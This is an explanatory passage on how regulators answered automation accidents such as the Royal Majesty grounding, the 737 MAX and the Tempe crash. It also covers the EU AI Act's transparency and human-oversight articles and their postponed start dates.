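After the Royal Majesty grounding, the NTSB recommended alarms that continue until somebody silences them, and data standards that show when a position is only an estimate. International rules for ships built from July 2002 require an integrated bridge system to alert the watch officer immediately, with both a sound and a visual signal, when any part fails. The Royal Majesty's alarm, a one-second chirp in another room, would probably not meet that standard. The rule came after the accident, but other accidents and years of work on bridge design may have contributed to it.

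Before the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in late 2020, it required MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading. It also required a working alert for when the sensors disagreed, and simulator training for pilots. These measures address the design as well as the missing information, which is sensible because the crew in one crash had already received instructions.

The rules for cars are less uniform. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies testing automated cars on public roads to submit a safety assessment. NHTSA (2020) addressed the recommendation in a letter to the board. Such an assessment informs the regulator rather than the driver. A United Nations regulation on driver assistance, in force since September 2024, requires the system to monitor whether the driver is engaged and bars manufacturers from describing the system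 misleadingly. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations.

The European Union's AI Act covers operators of many kinds of "high-risk" system. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limits and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. These instructions go to the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses the system, so an employer may receive information that the operator never reads.

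Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Neither article requires a reason for every action, so a robotic arm with a stop button and a good manual might comply without showing its user why it turned right.

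These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

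Even then, the two articles will not apply directly to most machines like those in this section. Cars, ships' equipment and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, and the European Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it makes new rules under those laws.

It is also unclear how much a duty to warn people about automation bias can achieve. The manufacturer of the Royal Majesty's autopilot had already warned in its instructions that a navigator might lose interest in watching a system that worked faultlessly, and the master testified that he had read all the manuals.
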